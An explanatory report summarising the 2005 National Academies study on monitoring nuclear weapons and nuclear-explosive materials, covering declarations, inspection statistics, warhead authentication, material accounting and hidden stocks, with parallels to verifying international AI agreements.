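# The 2005 National Academy of Sciences study on monitoring nuclear weapons, and its use in designing verification for AI agreements

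## Why the study was made and what it set out to assess

The National Research Council's *Monitoring Nuclear Weapons and Nuclear-Explosive Materials* (2005) assesses how well outsiders could check the world's nuclear weapons and the materials that go into them. The Committee on International Security and Arms Control (CISAC), a standing committee of the US National Academy of Sciences, wrote it; the National Research Council is the Academy's operating arm. The study covers all nuclear weapons, from those on long-range missiles to those in storage, and the uranium and plutonium from which a state could build more. Earlier arms control agreements had dealt with only parts of this.

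The committee concluded that inspectors could confirm, with high confidence, a state's declaration of what it holds and where. The tools for this either existed in 2005 or needed only some further development. But inspectors may never find something a state leaves out of its declaration. Years of monitoring would reduce this risk, but the committee thought Russia could probably still hide the equivalent of several hundred weapons, and it called a degree of uncertainty "inescapable".

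Designers of AI agreements face the same two tasks. Suppose several governments agree that nobody will release a powerful AI model widely before it passes certain safety tests. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides the checking in two. Inspectors would have to confirm that each side's declared uses of compute (the processing power that trains and runs AI models) follow the rules. They would also have to establish that there are no undeclared uses, by accounting for the work done in known data centers and ruling out secret data centers or large scattered collections of chips. CISAC worked through the nuclear version of both tasks twenty years earlier, drawing on decades of real inspections.

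### Counting launchers instead of warheads

As of 2005, no treaty between Washington and Moscow had provided for direct checks on nuclear warheads. Warheads are small and easy to hide, and states are secretive about them. Launchers, such as missile silos and bombers, are easier to observe. From the early 1960s, the United States and the Soviet Union could count each other's launchers by reconnaissance satellite without asking permission. These satellites and other remote sensors became known as national technical means. Negotiators used launchers as a proxy for warheads. To get from launchers to warheads, the National Research Council explains, each side could intercept the radio data that missiles send back during test flights and work out the largest number of warheads each type of missile was designed to carry.

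The first agreements of this kind came out of the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I) in 1972. One of them, the Interim Agreement, froze the two sides' long-range ballistic missile forces for five years, although each could add submarine launchers if it gave up older ones, according to Atomic Archive's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty I*. Each side relied on its own satellites and sensors to check the other's compliance. In the text, which NTI (the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a US nonprofit) reproduces, both sides promised not to interfere with each other's satellites and sensors or to conceal things deliberately. They also set up a standing commission where either could raise a suspicion. The agreement did not count warheads, and it left bombers to the next round of talks.

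The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 introduced on-site inspections. It banned all American and Soviet ground-based nuclear missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometers, and each side watched the other destroy its missiles and launchers. Inspectors were also permanently stationed at the gates of certain missile factories, where they could X-ray large departing containers for banned missiles. The destruction and inspections did not cover the warheads from these missiles. Each side could put its warheads back into storage, and the committee thought that some may later have gone onto missiles that the treaty still allowed.

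The first Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START I), which the two countries signed in 1991, went furthest. It held each side to 1,600 long-range missiles and bombers, corresponding to 6,000 "accountable" weapons. To calculate the number of weapons, the treaty counted every missile or bomber of a given type as carrying the same assigned number. To support this rule, the parties exchanged detailed data every six months, left certain missile test data unencrypted and accepted 12 types of on-site inspection. One type let inspectors check the missiles' actual loads. According to the study's second chapter, *Nuclear Weapons*, a party could request up to 10 of these inspections a year. Its inspectors chose a base and then a launcher. The hosts removed the missile's shroud and put covers over the reentry vehicles, the cones that hold the warheads. The inspectors could then see that there was no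 room for more than the permitted number, without seeing the cones themselves.

Even START I limited only deployed long-range weapons, not those in storage, and it did not require warheads removed from missiles to be dismantled. It also did not cover nonstrategic weapons, such as those for shorter-range missiles and tactical aircraft. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI 2003) noted that, with a few exceptions, states had never had to declare their warheads or military nuclear material. This left a large gap in what outsiders knew. Some official US estimates of Russia's total stockpile had a margin of error of "plus or minus 5,000" weapons, mostly because of uncertainty about the nonstrategic ones.

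American officials had tried to close this gap in the 1990s. In September 1994 Presidents Clinton and Yeltsin agreed to exchange detailed information on their warhead totals, and in June 1995 the United States gave Russia a draft agreement. The draft covered current inventories, the number of weapons dismantled each year since 1980 and the material produced each year since 1970. Russia declined to discuss it. The two sides took up warhead transparency again in 1997 as part of the plan for a START III treaty, but they never opened formal negotiations.

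In 1991 and 1992 the American and Soviet, later Russian, presidents each promised to withdraw and dismantle many of their nonstrategic weapons, but they did not agree on definitions or inspections. When some people later accused Russia of redeploying such weapons, Russia denied it, and the two countries had no agreed procedure for settling the dispute. By early 2005 neither the United States nor Russia had verified the dismantlement of any of the other's weapons. Ukraine came closer. After it gave up the Soviet weapons on its soil, it won the right to send three-person teams into Russian plants to watch Russia dismantle them.

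A gap of this kind matters more as arsenals shrink. A few hundred hidden warheads would add little to a deployed force of 6,000, but could double one limited to 300. CISAC judged that the United States and Russia would almost certainly insist on verifying the weapons themselves if they wanted to go much below the levels they had agreed by 2002.

### How the study came about

In 2000, when START III was still nominally planned, the US Department of Energy, which runs the American nuclear weapons laboratories, asked CISAC to examine a more comprehensive approach to nuclear arms reduction. According to the study's preface, US policy then changed in ways that reduced the immediate interest in comprehensive formal agreements. The George W. Bush administration held that detailed treaties restricted the United States too much and that the new relationship with Russia made them unnecessary.

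The Moscow Treaty of May 2002 came out of that view. Bush had wanted to make reductions by informal declaration, and agreed to a treaty only because President Putin insisted. It committed each country to reduce its "operationally deployed" strategic weapons to between 1,700 and 2,200 by the end of 2012. The treaty finally limited weapons rather than missiles, but it contained no monitoring provisions. Verification would depend on satellites and on the START I inspections, which were due to end in December 2009, three years before the deadline for the reductions. The US Senate approved the treaty by 95 votes to 0, but attached conditions that registered its concern about the missing verification.

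A later treaty, New START, restored inspections for a time. According to NTI, the United States and Russia halted them during the COVID-19 pandemic, and Russia then refused to restart them and suspended its participation in the treaty in February 2023. The treaty expired in February 2026. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*, no treaty now caps strategic nuclear weapons, for the first time since 1972.

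CISAC continued the study after 2002 because it thought the technical questions would still matter after the policy changed. The same monitoring methods could help to confirm that North Korea had given up a weapons program, or that Russia was guarding its uranium properly against theft. The committee had some standing to study these questions, because the Academy had founded it in 1980 as a private channel between American and Soviet scientists at a time when relations between their countries were very bad.

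The study's chairs were Steve Fetter of the University of Maryland and William Burns, a retired Army major general who had directed the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency. Spurgeon Keeny, a former head of the Arms Control Association, guided the drafting from 2002. John Holdren of Harvard, who chaired CISAC until the end of 2004, and the Stanford physicist Wolfgang Panofsky wrote substantial portions. The Department of Energy, the MacArthur Foundation and the Academies themselves funded the study.

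Eight outside experts reviewed the draft, including the physicists Sidney Drell and Frank von Hippel. The Academies did not ask them to endorse the conclusions, and they did not see the final version, so their role as reviewers does not mean they agreed with it. Bruce Alberts, then president of the Academy, wrote in the preface that the result was more optimistic than most people working on these issues might have expected.

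### Terms and quantities

The National Research Council study distinguishes three often-confused terms in definitions printed with its introduction. Transparency means that the observed state provides information or access, by agreement or on its own initiative, which makes monitoring easier. Monitoring is gathering information about weapons and related facilities, whether or not the state has declared them or an agreement covers them. It includes inspections and national technical means, as well as information from newspapers, defectors and spies. Verification is a government or agency's judgment, based on everything it knows, of whether the other party has complied or a declaration is accurate. For example, a state that opens a bunker is being transparent, inspectors who count the containers inside are monitoring, and officials who later compare that count with satellite pictures to judge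 compliance are verifying.

The committee uses "nuclear-explosive material" to mean any mixture that can sustain an explosive chain reaction, given enough of it in a suitable form. In practice, this means uranium or plutonium. Natural uranium is only about 0.7 percent uranium-235, the isotope that matters for a bomb, and nearly all the rest is uranium-238. Enrichment plants raise the proportion of uranium-235. At 20 percent, the material counts as highly enriched uranium and as nuclear-explosive, although weapon designers prefer more than 90 percent. Plutonium is practically absent from nature. It forms when uranium-238 absorbs neutrons in a reactor, and a chemical plant must then separate it from the intensely radioactive used fuel. Almost any mix of plutonium isotopes can be used in a weapon. Both materials are difficult and costly to produce, and the committee regarded access to them as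 the main constraint on who can build a bomb.

To estimate how many weapons a stock of material could produce, inspectors use the "significant quantity" set by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN-linked body that inspects civilian nuclear programs. It is 8 kilograms of plutonium, or highly enriched uranium containing 25 kilograms of uranium-235. The agency defines it as the approximate amount with which one cannot rule out the possibility of making a nuclear explosive, and it allows for losses in manufacture, as the National Research Council notes. This planning figure differs from the critical mass. A bare sphere of weapon-grade uranium goes critical at about 60 kilograms, while a design that compresses the metal can work with considerably less.

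The committee estimated that the world had about 30,000 nuclear weapons in 2005, 95 percent of them American or Russian, and that military and civilian facilities held enough material for about 100,000 more. A short summary by Fetter and Rusek, also titled *Monitoring Nuclear Weapons and Nuclear-Explosive Materials*, lists about 1,900 metric tons of highly enriched uranium, nearly all of it military, and 490 tons of plutonium outside used fuel, almost half of it in civilian programs. Dividing these amounts by the significant quantities gives roughly 76,000 weapons' worth of uranium and 61,000 of plutonium. The total is well over 100,000, though it presumably includes material already inside warheads.

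The number of warheads has since fallen by more than half. Kristensen and Korda (2026), in *World nuclear forces*, estimate 12,187 in January 2026, with about 9,745 in military stockpiles for potential use and the rest retired. SIPRI (2026) lists 5,420 for Russia and 5,042 for the United States, so their joint share is down to about 86 percent. These are still outsiders' estimates, and governments are disclosing less. Britain stopped publishing the size of its arsenal in 2021, and France announced the same step in March 2026 (SIPRI, *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks*, 2026).

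### Method and limits

The committee first asked what the available tools could achieve if the United States, Russia and other countries cooperated by sharing the relevant information and admitting inspectors, within limits set by their need to protect secrets. It then asked what a state could do undetected if it only pretended to cooperate, while hiding part of its stock or running a secret production line. When the study is quoted as finding "high confidence", that phrase applies only to declared sites under the assumption of cooperation.

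The committee set out to judge confidence in monitoring qualitatively, based on what monitoring would show and how well it would cover the possible ways of cheating. Some chapters calculate a probability or a margin of error for a particular task, but the committee did not combine these into a single probability of catching a violator.

Most of the analysis concerns the United States and Russia, which had by far the largest stocks and the longest experience of inspecting each other. The committee thought it reasonable to assume that solutions found there would work elsewhere "with appropriate adjustments". It did not test that assumption at any length, though it acknowledged that a country with a small arsenal has more to fear from revealing where its weapons are. It also assumed that the inspected state would have good internal records, because a government that does not know what it owns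 cannot make a useful declaration.

CISAC chose not to make recommendations about US nuclear policy because it thought others had already argued those choices at length. It also chose not to consider how to respond when monitoring reveals a clear violation, which it regarded as a political question that would depend on the circumstances. The second omission matters more for treaty design, because a state that expects no consequences has little reason to fear detection.

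## Checking declared warheads and materials

In the system CISAC described, a state declares its weapons, and inspectors compare the declaration with what they find at the declared sites. The weapons chapter of the National Academies study sets out four levels of detail for these declarations. At the first, a state gives the total number of its weapons, how many it assembled and dismantled in each year since its first nuclear test, and its plans for the next five years. The second breaks the total down by type and status (deployed, in reserve or awaiting dismantlement). The third, a facility-level declaration, adds the name and location of every site that holds or handles weapons, with maps and the number of each type. Inspections only become possible at this level, because inspectors need to know where to go. The fourth is an itemized list with the serial number, type, status and location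 of every weapon.

The committee saw no persuasive security reason for the five nuclear weapon states recognized by the Non-Proliferation Treaty to keep their totals secret. It did not expect states to consider itemized lists seriously any time soon, although it thought very deep cuts would eventually require them. Totals are much easier to falsify than itemized lists. But if states wait until they trust each other enough to exchange the lists, they lose the chance to record and check their stockpiles in the meantime, and those records would help build that trust.

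### Sealed lists

Encryption would let a state declare where its weapons are without revealing every location. The state could write one line for each weapon, encrypt each line with a different key, and hand over the whole encrypted file. Later, the other side would choose some lines, receive only the keys to those lines, and send inspectors to check whether the weapons are at the listed locations. The number of lines would reveal the size of the arsenal, so a state that wanted to hide that too could add dummy lines.

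Alternatively, the state could hand over only a "message digest" of each line, a short string of fixed length that a public formula, called a hash function, computes from a text. Anyone with the text can compute the digest, but nobody can work back from the digest to the text. When inspectors choose a digest, the state shows them the matching line. They run the formula on it, and if they get the same digest, they know the state has not altered the line since the original exchange. Each line contains a long string of random characters. Without these, the other side could run the formula on every plausible combination of serial number and base until it found a match.

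The method fails if a state can find two different lines with the same digest, because it could then reveal whichever one suited the inspection. The committee used the hash function SHA-1 as its example and suggested using longer digests, or several functions together, to guard against future discoveries. In 2017, researchers produced two files with the same SHA-1 digest, so a system built today would need a newer function.

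Sealed lists also make cheating harder to plan, because a state must decide whether to lie when it hands over the list, before it knows which entries the other side will open.

### Random inspection

Inspectors can test a list by checking a random sample of its entries. Suppose the list has several thousand entries and 5 percent of them are false. Each check then has a 95 percent chance of turning up a genuine entry, so the chance that 60 checks find only genuine entries is 0.95^60, or a little under 5 percent. The inspectors therefore have about a 95 percent chance of finding at least one false entry. In general, the chance of finding at least one is 1 − (1 − F)^n, where F is the false share and n is the number of checks. The size of the stockpile hardly affects this chance as long as inspectors sample less than about a tenth of it.

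The study includes a graph of how the chance of detection rises with the number of missiles inspected. The early inspections add the most. Doubling the number that gives a 90 percent chance raises it to 99 percent. Small violations are much harder to find, as the same formula shows:

| Share of entries that are false | Checks needed for a 90% chance of finding one | Chance of finding one with 60 checks |
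|---|---|---|
| 10% | 22 | 99.8% |
| 5% | 45 | 95% |
| 1% | 230 | 45% |

In the committee's example, a state declares 500 missiles with four warheads each but secretly puts eight on 100 of them. Under the START I limit of ten warhead inspections a year, random inspections would have a 90 percent chance of exposing this in the first year and a 99 percent chance within two years.

When inspectors find nothing, their confidence that the state is honest depends on both the chance of detection and what they believed beforehand. If they thought there was a 10 percent chance of cheating on this scale, ten clean inspections with a combined 90 percent chance of detecting it would reduce that to about 1 percent. They can do better than random choice if intelligence points them to a suspicious site. But these inspections cover only declared sites, so they would miss a weapon in an undeclared tunnel.

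As soon as inspectors named a storage site, all weapon movements there would stop. The inspectors would then choose a bunker and check its contents against the list. The hosts could drape the weapons before the check. The committee thought the hosts could point out which objects were weapons, since they would have little reason to claim extra ones. For a closed canister that supposedly holds something other than a weapon, inspectors could place a weak neutron source on one side and a detector on the other. This would reveal plutonium, which emits neutrons itself, or shielding that absorbs them.

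### Showing that a sealed object is a warhead

The hosts' incentives change when a weapon is due for dismantlement. A state could hand over a dummy, take credit for destroying a warhead and keep the real one in a secret store. Inspectors therefore need evidence that the container holds a genuine warhead, even though the owner will not let them see inside.

Inspectors check a declared warhead mainly by measuring its radiation. The plutonium and uranium in a warhead emit gamma rays at characteristic energies, and the surrounding materials absorb and scatter some of them, so each type of weapon produces its own spectrum outside the casing. In the template method, inspectors record the spectrum of a weapon they believe to be genuine and compare the spectra of later objects with it. The United States and Russia had each used this method for decades to identify their own weapons.

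Sandia National Laboratories, a US weapons laboratory, developed the Trusted Radiation Identification System for this purpose. Tests took place at the Pantex plant in Texas, where the United States assembles and dismantles its warheads. According to the National Research Council summary by Fetter and Rusek, the system divided the spectrum into 16 energy bands and discarded two. For each remaining band, it squared the difference between the object's count and the template's, then divided by the variance, a measure of the scatter expected from chance. It added up the results and divided by the number of degrees of freedom, roughly the number of bands. Radioactive decay is random, so two readings of the same weapon always differ a little, and a true match scores about 1. A much higher score means chance cannot explain the difference.

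| Object | Template A | Template B | Template C | Template D | Template E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type A (three weapons) | 0.8–0.9 | 90–92 | 31–32 | 7.7–8.5 | 42–45 |
| Type B | 496 | 0.8 | 140 | 336 | 491 |
| Type C | 63 | 43 | 0.9 | 34 | 128 |
| Type D | 11 | 102 | 26 | 0.6 | 46 |
| Type E | 55 | 174 | 86 | 31 | 1.0 |

Weapons scored between 0.6 and 1.0 against their own template, and the closest wrong type scored 7.7. The tests also included four weapon components. The secondary from a type E weapon (the part that supplies most of the explosive energy) came closest to a false match, scoring 6.4 against the template for the whole weapon. A pass mark of 2 or 3 would have sorted every object correctly. However, the published results cover only genuine American weapons and parts, not decoys designed to fool the detector.

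Weapons that contain only very pure uranium are harder to check because their radiation is weak and easy to shield. Oak Ridge National Laboratory built a system that fires neutrons into the object and measures the response. In a blind test, the system distinguished 16 types of weapons and components. The committee expected inspectors to use it only if the simpler method proved inadequate, because more complex equipment is harder to trust.

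In the attribute method, inspectors check whether an object has properties that every genuine one should have, so they don't need a reference weapon. The United States built a prototype for the plutonium cores of dismantled Russian weapons, which were to go into a US-funded store at Mayak. Among other things, it tested the plutonium's isotope mix, time since last purification, mass and symmetry. American scientists demonstrated it to a Russian team at Los Alamos in August 2000. The minimum mass was only half a kilogram, which the committee believed was well below the average, because a realistic figure might have revealed design information. Low thresholds make it easier to build a cheap dummy that passes. The committee concluded that high confidence would probably require both attribute checks and comparison with a reference weapon.

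Either method collects data that could reveal how the weapon works, so the equipment needs an information barrier. The detector and computer sit inside a shielded enclosure, and the inspectors see only a green or red light. This protects the host's secrets, but the inspectors must rely on a machine they cannot see inside during the measurement, and the host might have rigged it to show green every time. To address this, the committee proposed that the host build several identical units. The inspectors would choose one for the measurements and take another apart in their own laboratory. They could also test the chosen unit on unclassified objects and put seals on it.

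The first template is harder to trust, because if the host presents a decoy for the original measurement, every identical decoy will match the template. The committee suggested choosing a weapon of each type at random, monitoring its dismantlement closely and making the template from that weapon and its parts. The two sides could then keep the template in a safe with two combinations, one for each side.

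### Tags, seals and portals

Once inspectors have identified a weapon, they need to keep track of it. A tag identifies an object uniquely, and a seal shows whether anyone has opened it. A bundle of optical fibers looped through a clasp can do both, because light shining through it makes a pattern that is extremely difficult to copy. Tags also make random inspection more powerful. If every declared weapon must carry one, a single untagged weapon is evidence of a violation, even if inspectors have not counted the whole stockpile. The host may worry that a tag contains a hidden sensor, so the committee proposed that the two sides make the tags together and each take random samples to study in a laboratory.

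Portal monitoring controls what enters and leaves a site. The inspected side fences the site, the inspectors watch the fence with sensors, and all traffic passes through gates where inspectors can examine it. The INF Treaty allowed this for 13 years at missile plants in Votkinsk, Russia, and Magna, Utah, with up to 30 inspectors at each. Warheads are much smaller than missiles and easier to disguise, so a warhead portal would need radiation detectors as well as visual checks. The committee thought remote monitoring could replace some of the inspectors. In a system from Los Alamos, each container in a bunker is covered with a blanket that holds magnets and a radio tag, and a camera and a magnetic sensor trigger an alarm if anything moves.

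### Accounting for materials

Inspectors can count warheads and their parts as separate objects. Uranium and plutonium also exist in bulk, as metal, oxides and other compounds, and accounting for them requires weighing and analysis. Errors in these measurements add to the uncertainty in any national total. A declaration would cover the quantity, location, chemical form and isotopic composition of each stock.

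Outside checks depend on the state's own records of its warheads and materials. The materials chapter of the National Research Council study describes the computerized inventory that the United States keeps of government and private stocks of nuclear material. The study's executive summary calls monitoring "of limited value" without competent national accounting and protection. In some countries, better domestic record-keeping and security would do more for international monitoring than any new inspection right. Outside inspectors can also expose weak accounting, though publishing too much could help thieves.

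The United States and Russia had already monitored material in practice. In 1993, the United States agreed to buy 500 metric tons of highly enriched uranium from dismantled Russian weapons over 20 years, after Russia diluted it into reactor fuel. Russian plants cut the metal into shavings, converted it to gas and blended it from about 90 percent uranium-235 down to about 4 percent. American inspectors had access to four plants, and instruments at the blending points automatically measured the flow and enrichment. The National Academies committee had high confidence that the fuel came from highly enriched uranium. To be equally sure that the uranium came from warheads, inspectors would also have needed a template or attribute check when it arrived.

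Negotiations over the Mayak store were less successful. A 1999 draft would have let American monitors check containers in up to 120 randomly chosen storage shafts a year, enough to give them a better than 99 percent chance of catching a violation that affected 4 percent of the shafts. By early 2005 the two governments had still not agreed on the terms.

### Confidence, intrusion and formal treaties

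More confidence generally requires more intrusion, as the options for monitoring dismantlement show. Inspectors could check the weapons that go into a plant and the parts that come out. This would hardly disturb the work, but the parts might have come from older weapons or a hidden store. Portals around the whole plant would be expensive, and the plants are so large that a state could still hide weapons inside. Inspectors could get high confidence by following each weapon through the rooms where technicians take it apart, but that would bring them close to some of the most sensitive work a state does.

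In *Negotiating Nuclear Verification*, Mayhew, Bernstein and colleagues (2026) expect that verification may have to become more intrusive as arsenals shrink, because each hidden weapon then matters more. But more intrusive verification also costs more, and they say cost was the main reason Washington and Moscow let START I lapse in 2009 and negotiated New START with lighter procedures.

CISAC thought the more intrusive measures belonged in formal treaties, which can define what counts as a weapon, specify what inspectors may do and provide a way to settle disputes. But treaty negotiations are slow and often fail. A government can make a voluntary declaration quickly, and the committee thought the United States could publish its totals without any risk to its security. However, the United States would lose bargaining leverage if Russia did not respond, and nobody could properly check the figures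 without agreed definitions. The committee thought confidential declarations between governments could provide most of the security benefits, although they would do less to reassure the public and states without nuclear weapons.

### What has happened since 2005

No treaty has ever directly verified that an object is a nuclear warhead. Systems for identifying warheads exist, but according to Mayhew and colleagues, no treaty has used them. The closest precedents are more limited. START I inspectors could use radiation detectors to confirm that an object was not a weapon. Under the INF Treaty, neutron detectors could distinguish a missile with one warhead from one with three.

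Several groups of governments have worked on the problem outside treaties. From 1996 to 2002, the United States, Russia and the IAEA developed an attribute system with an information barrier for surplus weapons material. When political support faded, they had addressed only plutonium and had not settled how to authenticate the equipment. Britain and Norway worked on dismantlement procedures from 2007 to 2015 to see how a state without nuclear weapons could take part without learning weapons secrets. The United States and Sweden joined them in a four-country partnership from 2015 to 2019. A broader international partnership has studied the whole life cycle of a weapon since 2014.

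Zero-knowledge methods, a newer approach to the information barrier, are meant to prove that an object is a warhead without collecting any secret data. For example, the host could load a set of detectors in advance with the inverse of the pattern that a genuine warhead produces. A genuine warhead would then bring every detector to the same total, and the inspectors would see a flat image with no design information in it. A decoy would leave visible irregularities. The host could not safely load a pattern to suit the decoy, because the inspectors would decide at random which detectors to use on the reference warhead and which on the object under test. Mayhew and colleagues consider these methods promising but complex, and unfamiliar to the officials who would have to accept them. Other researchers propose to skip the measurement and use tags and sensors to track declared warheads between known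 sites. They would rely on the difficulty of faking a whole network of movements that the other side can partly observe.

The National Academies returned to the subject in an interim report in 2021 and a final report, *Nuclear Proliferation and Arms Control Monitoring, Detection, and Verification*, in 2023. The final report's summary describes practical warhead confirmation, especially with trusted information barriers, as "not yet mature". American and British researchers had become much better at detecting plutonium at a portal, but still needed a system that also detected highly enriched uranium and explosives. The report called for a test site where independent teams could try to defeat the equipment, and noted that there had been no lasting joint research with Russia or China. In 2005 CISAC had expected the necessary tools to need at most "some additional development", which was too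 optimistic for warhead confirmation.

The inspections that did exist have ended. In late 2020, the first Trump administration offered Russia a short extension of New START in return for new verification measures and a freeze on warheads, but Russia rejected the offer, according to the Federation of American Scientists. President Biden then agreed to the single five-year extension that the treaty allowed. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, which also ended the data exchanges. The Arms Control Association's *New START on the Brink* reports that President Putin demanded at the time that the United States stop supporting Ukraine and bring Britain and France into arms control talks. By January 2025, the US State Department could say only that Russia had probably been close to the limit on deployed warheads during much of 2024 and might have exceeded it by a small number.

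When New START expired on February 5, 2026, the United States had not replied to a Russian offer to keep to the treaty's central limits informally. It said it wanted a new, modernized treaty instead, according to Liang's *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty* (2026). In November, the American, Chinese and Russian presidents met in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks, but they set no timetable and announced no arms control talks, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

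## Finding hidden stocks and secret production

If a state leaves a weapon out of its declaration, inspectors have no record to check or location to visit. CISAC considered this the largest challenge for a system meant to cover all weapons and materials. Anyone looking for undeclared AI chips would face a similar problem.

The committee treated old stocks and new production separately, because new production leaves many more signs that others could detect. A state can hide old weapons by moving them to a secret site and presenting false records to show that it either never built them or dismantled them long ago. To make new ones, it needs uranium, industrial plants and hundreds of workers. In the executive summary, the National Research Council calls finding old stocks "the most difficult task". The committee set aside the case of a state that openly turns declared material into weapons,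 because others would see it happening.

### Searching for old stocks

Existing weapons bunkers are easy to identify in satellite images, so a cheating state would choose something like a warehouse in an industrial district. According to the National Research Council, a building the size of a house could hold hundreds of weapons. Their radiation is detectable only within about 100 meters, and shielding shortens that distance. The weapons would occasionally need new parts, such as batteries, but a few people could install these without attracting attention, and ordinary vans could move the weapons between sites. The committee thought that satellites and other remote sensors would probably fail to detect weapons hidden this way.

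The surest way to find hidden stocks or secret production is through someone who knows about them. Mordechai Vanunu, a nuclear technician, disclosed Israel's weapons work, and even Iraq and North Korea had high-level defectors. To encourage such reports, an agreement could include "societal verification", which the physicist Joseph Rotblat wrote about in the early 1990s. Each state would pass laws that forbid its citizens to take part in violations, require them to report any they know of to an international commission, and protect those who report. Inspectors could also ask for confidential interviews with the people most likely to know. A government could screen its staff, but it could never be sure that all of them would stay loyal. However, keeping a hidden store takes few people, and witnesses would have to rely on a promise of protection from the government they were exposing.

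Inspectors can also audit the records. For each type of weapon, the number assembled minus the number taken apart or exploded in tests should equal the declared stock. To hide weapons, a state would have to falsify these figures. Forensic tests can reveal recent changes to paper documents, and old satellite pictures may show trucks leaving a plant in a month when its records list no work.

Records of material have to balance too. In the committee's example, an enrichment plant turns 1,000 kilograms of natural uranium into 4 kilograms of highly enriched uranium and 996 kilograms of depleted uranium. The natural uranium contains 7.1 kilograms of uranium-235, of which 3.6 kilograms end up in the highly enriched uranium and 3.5 in the depleted uranium. If the recorded amounts don't add up, either someone measured badly or material is missing. But early weapons programs were in a hurry and often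 kept poor records of waste and leftovers. Some records no longer exist, and electronic ones may be impossible to authenticate.

### Nuclear archaeology

Scientists can check the records against physical traces at old plants. Many plutonium reactors contain graphite blocks, which slow neutrons. The neutrons that turn uranium into plutonium also change impurities in the graphite, such as titanium, into heavier isotopes. Scientists can drill out samples, measure the isotope ratios and work out how many neutrons passed through the block over the reactor's life. With a computer model of the reactor, they can then estimate its total plutonium production. This method is called nuclear archaeology, and its reported error can be as low as 2 percent.

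The nine American graphite reactors at Hanford made 76.4 tons of plutonium, so even a 2 percent margin is about 1.5 tons, or nearly 190 significant quantities. Five other American reactors, which made 36.1 tons, used heavy water instead of graphite, and no comparable method existed for them in 2005. Russia had made essentially all its plutonium in 13 graphite reactors, so the technique would suit it well. But Russia planned to entomb the closed reactors, which would make sampling much harder, and nobody had funded a proposed joint experiment.

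Uranium is more difficult. In principle, inspectors could calculate how much enriched uranium a country had made by measuring all its depleted uranium. But the US Department of Energy alone stored about 500,000 tons of depleted uranium in some 60,000 cylinders, from decades of making both weapon material and reactor fuel. The committee thought a full survey would be very expensive and probably still too inaccurate to be useful. Inspectors could instead test a random sample of cylinders to see whether their age and contents match the records.

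### South Africa

South Africa gave inspectors an unusually good chance to test whether a declaration was complete. It built six nuclear weapons in the 1980s, began dismantling them in July 1990 and announced this in March 1993. The government gave the IAEA a history of the program and a list of the people involved, and let inspectors visit any relevant site and interview former staff.

The inspectors easily confirmed that the declared uranium was in storage. To find out whether there was more, they used the enrichment plant's records to recalculate its production day by day. Their result matched the declaration to within 25 kilograms, about 5 percent of the declared highly enriched uranium. The IAEA considers 25 kilograms enough for a first weapon.

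Sample measurements helped settle an apparent discrepancy by confirming that the depleted uranium contained much more uranium-235 than the official accounts showed. The agency decided that measuring all 370 tons would cost too much for the extra confidence. It found no evidence of missing material, which is weaker than proof that none was missing. South Africa's program may have been the smallest and shortest of any that produced a weapon, and the committee expected much greater difficulty with the larger powers.

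### How much a state could hide

Some uncertainty remains even when a government counts its own material. The official US estimate of plutonium produced or acquired was 2.8 tons higher than the amount in stock plus all known losses and uses, a gap of 2.5 percent. For outside inspectors, the committee put the accounting uncertainty at at least 2 percent for plutonium and 4 percent for highly enriched uranium. It defined this uncertainty as two standard errors, so the true stock has about a 95 percent chance of being within that distance of the estimate.

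The committee showed that a state risks detection even if it hides no more than this margin. Suppose a state has 100 tons of material and the inspectors' estimate is accurate to ±2 tons, so one standard error, *s*, is 1 ton. The state hides an amount *h* and declares the rest. The inspectors become suspicious if the declaration is more than 2 tons below their estimate, so the hidden material goes unnoticed unless their estimate is too high by more than 2*s* − *h*. If errors follow a bell curve, the chance that it goes unnoticed is Φ(2 − *h*/*s*), where Φ(*x*) is the share of the standard bell curve below *x*.

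| Hidden amount | Chance of escaping statistical detection | First weapons' worth, if plutonium |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98% | 0 |
| 0.4 tons | 94% | 50 |
| 1 ton | 84% | 125 |
| 2 tons | 50% | 250 |
| 4 tons | 2% | 500 |

An honest state would come under suspicion about 2 percent of the time. A state that hid 0.4 tons would run only a slightly higher risk, but one that hid 2 tons, the entire accounting uncertainty, would have an even chance of exposure. The committee therefore took one-fifth of the uncertainty as the amount a state could hide with confidence. A government willing to accept more risk could try to hide more.

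The committee applied this to each country's estimated stocks. It also took into account that experienced states can make more than one weapon from a significant quantity.

| Country | Accounting uncertainty, in significant quantities | One-fifth of that | Weapons' worth it could probably hide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | 2,000 | 400 | Several hundred |
| United States | 1,400 | 280 | Several hundred |
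| France | 60 | 12 | One or two dozen |
| Britain | 50 | 10 | One or two dozen |
| China | 40 | 8 | One or two dozen |
| Pakistan | 2 | Less than 1 | One or two at most |
| India, Israel | 1 each | Less than 1 | One or two at most |

These are rough judgments, and the committee listed several complications. The inspectors' estimate might be consistently too high or too low, by an amount that is hard to measure. A cheating state would not know in advance how precise the estimate would be, so it could not calculate how much it could safely hide. If inspectors already have reason to distrust a state, a declaration below their estimated range greatly strengthens the case against it.

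Inspectors also need to know how much material the declared weapons contain. Suppose a state declares 500 kilograms of plutonium, all of it in 100 weapons. If each weapon contains only 4 kilograms, the remaining 100 kilograms could be in 25 hidden weapons, even though the declared total is correct. States keep the amount per weapon secret, but dismantlement would gradually reveal it. If 50 of the weapons yielded 250 kilograms, inspectors could be reasonably confident about the other 50.

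The estimates cover only what a state could hide from the accounting. The state would also have to falsify its records convincingly and hope that no witness ever talked, which would lower its chance of avoiding detection by an amount the committee did not calculate. The committee still thought significant numbers of weapons could in theory remain hidden for many years, perhaps several decades.

### Secret production

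The committee was much more confident about finding new production. To make ten significant quantities a year, a state would need 40 to 80 tons of natural uranium each year, and satellites can easily identify mines and mills. If the state chose plutonium, a reactor making this much would give off about 250 megawatts of heat, as much as a small city, and infrared sensors on satellites can detect it. The committee considered it practically impossible to hide plutonium production.

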